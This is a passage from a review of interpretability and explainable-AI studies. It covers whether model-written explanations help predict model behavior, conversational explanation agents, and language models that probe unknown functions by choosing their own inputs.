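Hong and Roth's counts imply margins of error of two to three points for most of the Llama results, so even the small gain from reasons written afterwards is probably real. Single words did not help, which fits the weak results for highlighted words in the experiments with people.

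The larger gains are harder to interpret, because the prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini do not include the passage. An explanation could therefore help just by revealing what the passage contained. One question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's earlier reasoning mentioned that the passage covered only an Office of Western Medicine, which anyone could have seen from the passage itself. With this information, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted "NA".

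Another of their tests suggests that this accounts for much of the benefit. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers. Only the difference of about six points seems to reflect something particular to Llama.

Revealing the passage can't explain everything in the table, though. Adding one word to the most influential sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, although the sentence was still there. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, both versions added only 3.9 points, while the reasoning still added 17.9. How useful an attribution looks therefore depends heavily on which model makes the predictions. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match what people would do.

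The second question in each pair was also a different question rather than an edited version of the first, so the experiment doesn't test whether an explanation helps someone predict the effect of changing a few words. Hong and Roth also cite other recent work that supports self-written explanations, including a 2026 paper by Mayne, Kang and colleagues whose title includes the claim that they "help predict model behavior".

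### Asking a chatbot to run the query

A person can also probe a model without editing the input, by asking a chatbot what would happen if the input were different. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for text. The system explained three BERT-type classifiers, including one that labels tweets as offensive or not. Users could ask questions such as "How do you flip the prediction?", request influential words or similar examples, and submit some texts of their own.

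Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the answers helped people predict the classifiers' labels. Six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, each guessed the labels for nine texts. For each text, they read one explanation after another until they felt ready to guess. They were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation they had seen.

Without a control group, these scores can't show that the explanations helped. The classifier for tweets agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, so a careful reader could have predicted many of its answers from the tweets alone. Some explanations may also have revealed the classifier's answer. Accuracy was highest, at 94.7%, with written reasons, but a separate language model wrote these after being given the classifier's prediction. One published example mentions "multiple instances of insults", which makes the label easy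 to guess.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict a model's behavior more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation, but their study did not limit any participants to one explanation. Participants looked at about four explanations per text and chose when to stop.

Newer systems use a language model to work out what the user is asking. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the bird study) gives a language model access to 11 functions. For instance, one returns the prediction for a given case, and another shows how the prediction changes if the case is modified. The language model picks the function, fills in the details from the conversation and puts the result into words.

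TalkToModel, an older agent used for comparison, relies on fixed grammar rules. When a user asked "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?", TalkToModel responded to the second question by changing the patient's body mass index to 105, while the new agent correctly changed the glucose.

Thirty people without special knowledge of AI used both agents, in random order, to answer nine multiple-choice questions with each. The questions were about a model that predicts diabetes from a table of patient details, though some were only about the data, such as how many features it had. Participants answered 92.1% correctly with the new agent and 59.0% with the old one, excluding questions they said they couldn't answer. Counting those as wrong gives 84.1% and 53.3%. The new agent also needed fewer turns, 10.0 on average compared with 12.4.

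Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had the agent open while they answered, so they could look up the answers, as people may have done in the admissions experiment. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as better understanding of the model, but it shows only that people get correct answers more easily from a better interface. That is useful if they will always have one, but it doesn't show that they could predict the model without it. The model was also an ordinary classifier of tabular data, and the language model served only as the interface.

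That interface can introduce errors. In a separate test with 71 questions, the function's output did not fully support 6% to 9% of the interface's answers. A user who gets a surprising answer to a what-if question therefore can't be sure whether the classifier or the chatbot caused it.

Conversation can also help people understand and use static explanations. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people static explanations of image classifiers. A third then discussed the explanations with a language model trained for the purpose, a third discussed them with the same model before this training, and a third read about them on their own. The group with the trained model improved most, both in understanding the explanations and in using them to choose the best classifier. The group with the model before training could also ask questions, so the quality of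 the answers evidently mattered. Participants did not edit the classifiers' inputs, so this experiment is closer to the menu of questions that Mindlin and colleagues tested.

### Language models as experimenters

Some researchers have a language model probe an unknown function by choosing inputs, then test how well it has worked out the rule. This makes it easy to compare choosing inputs with seeing fixed examples, because a language model can start afresh in every condition.

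Schwettmann and colleagues built more than 2,000 such functions. One kind returns a high number for words related to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Another maps each input to a fact, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception for one part of the world. In one condition the model chose all its inputs, in another it got ten words that people had picked, and in a third it got the ten words and could then make further queries. A separate model judged each description of the rule by using it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would score 33%. The table gives the percentage correct:

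| Model | Concepts: own queries | Concepts: fixed examples | Concepts: both | Facts: own queries | Facts: fixed examples | Facts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 89 | 89 | 78 | 74 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 81 | 88 | 37 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 34 | 61 | 62 | 47 | 44 | 46 |

The introduction to *FIND* says that the models did better when they chose their own inputs, but the table shows that they did better on hidden concepts when they were given a fixed set of words. Models choosing their own inputs tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing if the concept is spiders or *The New York Times*. Two of the ten fixed words always belonged to the concept, so models given those words started with examples of it, while the others still had to find some. Someone editing a review has the same problem if they don't think of "Posting".

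GPT-4 did best on facts when it had the examples and could then run its own tests. Some of the functions are numerical and have random noise, and the instructions allow the model to submit the same input several times.

These models are now very old, but later experiments also suggest that it helps to start from examples. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three kinds of puzzle: short programs that transform lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and equations for a shopper's preferences. GPT-4o learned little from random examples after the first ten, but it kept improving if it then chose its own queries. Similarly, MacDonald and Frank found that people chose better examples after seeing some random ones.

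Geng and colleagues also ran a yoked control, giving GPT-4o the queries and results from an earlier run. The model did worse than when it chose its own queries, as people did in the antenna experiment. Llama-3.3-70B gained little from GPT-4o's queries and more from its own.

However, GPT-4o also stopped regularly to analyse the results in writing while it chose queries, and the yoked version got the data without this analysis. In another comparison, the analysis raised the score of the model that chose its queries from 43 to 51 on the programs and from 24 to 35 on the strings. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing may therefore come from extra thinking, much as the antenna designers may have benefited from extra time. In a fourth puzzle, a board game, choosing queries didn't help at all.

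More recent models don't always benefit from probing either. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), models watch a hidden program play a game and try to write a program that makes the same moves. They can also design up to five opponents per round to provoke revealing moves. Across four models and five games, reconstructions were better with this probing than without it in 16 of the 20 combinations, but the average gain was close to zero for two of the models. GPT-5.4-mini did clearly worse with probing in one game, a version of Snake. Probing also gave the models extra data, so the gains can't be attributed solely to their choice of opponents.

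An algorithm can choose better inputs to test than a language model chooses for itself. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) have a language model write many candidate programs that fit the examples so far. Their algorithm runs the candidates on possible inputs and picks the input whose result should narrow them down most. It then discards every candidate that gives the wrong output and repeats until one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the remaining probability. On most of the language models they tested, this method beat an agent that picked its own inputs, by up to 22 percentage points, and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples.

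The same idea would work for editing reviews. If an editor has eight equally plausible theories about why a classifier calls a review fake, and each edit can rule out half of those that remain, three edits are enough to find the right one. But the algorithm relies on the same input always giving the same output. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, a single chance answer of "genuine" could eliminate the correct theory. It would be safer to adjust each theory's probability after every result, as in the calculation for "My", and to repeat the most important edits.

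### How far language models can stand in for people

Language models may now be too good at this kind of task to show what people would learn. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game in which the player probes an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. All seven combinations of language model and software scored 100 within the first five rounds of every trial. The top human player scored 70 at best and 19 on average.

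Language models can still be used for the kind of check that Chen and colleagues make before recruiting people, here to test whether a set of edits contains enough information to find the rule. But a person might learn far less from the same edits, because the model can reread every query and result, while someone editing a review has to remember most of them or take notes.

A language model's failures are just as hard to generalize to people. GPT-4o often missed patterns in the equation puzzles because it didn't work through the data it had, whereas people who edit reviews may forget what they tried.
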